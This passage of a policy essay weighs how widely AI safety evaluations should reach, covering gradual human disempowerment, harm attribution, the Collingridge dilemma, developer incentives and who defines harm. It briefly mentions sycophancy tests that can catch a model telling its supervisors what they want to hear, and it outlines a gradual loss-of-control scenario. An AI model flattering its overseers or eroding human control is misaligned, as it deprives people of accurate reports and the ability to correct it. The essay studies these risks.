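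If Kulveit and colleagues are right, fewer jobs for young people could be an early sign of a catastrophic risk, and tests for dangerous capabilities would miss it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the strikes, protests, new laws and political movements that have often changed the course of a technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition to defeat it, because companies and countries that keep people in charge would lose to those that don't. They add that AI could help a state stop protests before they start.

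The total loss of influence depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that AI first reduces people's influence by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and that every lost point leads to the loss of *g* more points elsewhere. If *g* is below 1, the total loss is 5/(1 − *g*), which is 10 points when *g* is 0.5 and 50 points when *g* is 0.9. When *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence remains. If resistance restores 0.3 points for every point lost, a *g* of 0.9 becomes 0.6 and the total loss falls from 50 points to 12.5. Neither paper estimates anything like *g*, so their disagreement is about an unmeasured quantity.

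Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. They concede that researchers have no outside reference point for how well a society serves its members. A fall in workers' share of income would fit their account but could also have other causes.

Even if gradual disempowerment should be taken seriously, testing models may not be the way to detect it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control comes from no single agent or event. Managing it would therefore depend in large part on how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

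### Can anyone assign the harm to a model?

An evaluator can usefully attribute a harm to a model if replacing the model with another would change the amount of harm. Emotional attachment meets this condition, because people's attachment changed when Kirk and colleagues made one model warmer or colder. Effects on employment usually don't, because employers can switch to another company's model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights devotes part of its report to the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm.

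Extreme risks have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. They recommend measuring *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other tools. With a larger group of researchers, they judged that openly available models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but added a substantial risk of sexual images made without consent. AI has since helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, so the judgement about software needs revisiting. But the example shows that a social harm can be easier to attribute to a type of model than a security risk is.

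According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, Britain's AI Security Institute now limits itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Even when the perpetrator is known, evaluators still have to work out how much the model helped.

Releasing a model in stages to randomly chosen users could show whether it causes harms that appear in conversations or in users' well-being. That design wouldn't work for harms that arise through the labour market, where one person's use of AI affects other people. The evidence so far therefore supports testing individual models for sycophancy and emotional reliance, but not for job losses.

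### Can anyone foresee the harm before release?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many companies, laws and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The Collingridge dilemma resembles the "evidence dilemma" that governments face over AI, but puts more emphasis on how change becomes harder over time.

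Researchers have foreseen some kinds of social harm from AI, though not their size. Kleinberg and Raghavan published their theory of shared hiring algorithms in 2021, before ChatGPT, and STOC's committee expected more submissions. But Bommasani and colleagues' prediction about image models with a common base was wrong. Sobel, introducing the committee's report, said that AI's impact is "hard to accurately predict". One reason, according to Jedlička, is that people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it does. For example, an employer may stop hiring before any software can do the job.

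Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse and actively looking for mistakes. AI suits this approach better than cars did in one respect, because a company can change a chatbot overnight for everyone who uses it. But no company can recall a model the public has downloaded, and a profession that trains no beginners for five years can't quickly make up for the people it didn't train.

The dilemma supports part of the case for a narrow scope. A society can't learn by trial and error from a disaster it doesn't survive, so tests for such disasters have to come before release. For reversible harms, monitoring after release may be enough if somebody has the data and the power to act. But some social harms look reversible until people have reorganised their lives around the cause.

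To test how well they can foresee these harms, developers and independent researchers could publish numerical forecasts of emotional reliance or applications per job, for example, before each major release and check them a year later. If the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue, the case for assessing those harms before release would be weak.

### Would a result change what a developer does?

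A test is useful to a developer only if some possible result would change what the developer does. When OpenAI began testing for emotional reliance, it also trained GPT-5 to respond better. The manufacturer of the American health algorithm worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a less biased target. In both cases the company could change the product at modest cost, and the harm had already attracted bad publicity or soon would.

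Testing for a harm may be against a developer's interests if the developer can't prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies are willing to look for embarrassing answers because they can train a model not to give them. If a company convincingly demonstrates a harm it can't prevent, it has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders with different incentives to lead such tests, though they note that funding can influence outsiders too. The same reasoning applies to job losses. If a developer found that its model would eliminate 50,000 junior jobs, it could delay the release or raise the price, but competitors might then sell a similar model to the same employers.

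A government could still use that finding to plan training or unemployment support. Evaluators of social harms may therefore need to report their results to whoever can act on them, often ministries, schools or employers.

These examples show that test results sometimes affect companies' decisions, but companies seldom reveal the tests that changed nothing. A developer could show that its tests affect its decisions by stating before each release which results would delay it, and publishing the results and the decision afterwards. Regulators could then compare how developers responded to poor results on social harms and on cyberattacks.

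### Who may decide what counts as harm?

People who agree that AI should be safe may still disagree about what it should be safe from. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes safety as a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can work on together without agreeing on a definition. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety issue, while the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe under one text and unsafe under the other. Wang also recalls that at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

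Experts and companies currently make most of these choices. Dobbe notes that the first International AI Safety Report listed its risks without explaining how its 96 experts had chosen them or what they might have missed. Domino and Weedon add that companies design their risk lists partly to meet their own needs, such as complying with regulation, and that these lists then influence which risks others take seriously.

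Supporters of a narrow scope can argue from the same facts that, if the definition of social harm depends on values, a small group of evaluators has no mandate to impose its own. Governments may disagree, for example, about whether a filter is protection against discrimination or censorship. But a narrow scope involves value judgements too, because no experiment can determine the right threshold for deaths and injuries. New York's legislators first chose a higher threshold than California's and later accepted California's.

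Developers could consult the public. Meta and Stanford University have run forums in which thousands of people discussed questions such as whether chatbots should have romantic relationships with users. Tech Policy Press's *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* warns that such large consultations can dilute the concerns of those with the most to lose. In a representative forum of 1,000 people, a group making up 2% of the population would have about 20 seats. If all 20 opposed a system that everyone else found convenient, a poll of the forum would still show 98% support. Consulting only those 20 would give them a proper hearing but leave out people who benefit from the system or pay for it.

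Human rights law provides a list of rights drawn up independently of AI companies. On 6 October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* reports. The British committee identified three rights as fundamental in this area: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data, and an effective remedy. A regulator that measures threats to these rights can cite commitments states have already made.

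Even with rights as the standard, an evaluator has to decide how large a difference between groups counts as discrimination. Rights can also conflict, as when a filter against abuse removes legitimate speech. Some harms, such as the flood of papers at STOC and perhaps a slow loss of skill among doctors, are hard to describe as violations of anyone's rights.

It helps to separate naming a harm, measuring it and deciding how much is acceptable. Evaluators have special expertise only in measurement. Legislators, courts or panels of affected people can name the harms and set the acceptable levels, provided that evaluators write definitions clear enough for outsiders to challenge, as Wallach and colleagues recommend. Measurement also involves judgement, as the disagreements among ImpactBench's expert raters showed.

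Researchers could test how much it matters who defines a harm, though the results couldn't establish who should. They could ask developers, randomly chosen citizens and people directly affected to define the same harm separately, then test the same models against each definition. If the models ranked in much the same order every time, the choice of group would matter less for comparing models. If the order changed, a single published ranking would hide a political choice about whose definition to use.

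### Does a wider scope displace other work?

Each side accuses the other of taking attention away from what matters. The best experimental evidence concerns the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about existing harms. The experiment had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and had sometimes grown.

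People can worry about two things at once more easily than an institute can fund both, so the experiments provide little evidence about competition for budgets, staff or legislators' time. They also tested whether concern about catastrophes displaces concern about present harms, while supporters of a narrow scope fear the reverse, that work on bias or loneliness will displace work on catastrophes. The cuts that Lazar and Nelson described could be an example of safety research displacing work on present harms, but companies may have made them for other reasons, such as saving money.

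Whether the two kinds of work compete depends largely on who does them. An engineer who builds automated tests could spend the week testing models for either cyberattack capabilities or sycophancy, so those projects compete. A labour economist who studies payroll records couldn't easily switch to testing for biological weapons. Kulveit and colleagues want more economists, sociologists and political scientists in the field, and hiring them would reduce the time spent on existing evaluations only if the money came from the same budget.

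Some work serves both purposes. A test for sycophancy can reveal both a model that confirms a lonely user's delusions and one that tells its supervisors what they want to hear. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) found that people with different priorities wanted many of the same outcomes, and proposed research on those shared goals. One of the team, David Krueger, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Ball wants the American institute to keep its focus on catastrophic harm for now, but would later like it to help others test how well AI does ordinary jobs, such as updating a hospital's records.

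Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's remit could provide better evidence. If work on bias had been displacing security work, the institute should have completed more security tests per member of staff after February 2025 than before. But its budget, its methods and the models have also changed since then, so a fair comparison would need records of how staff divided their time before the remit changed.
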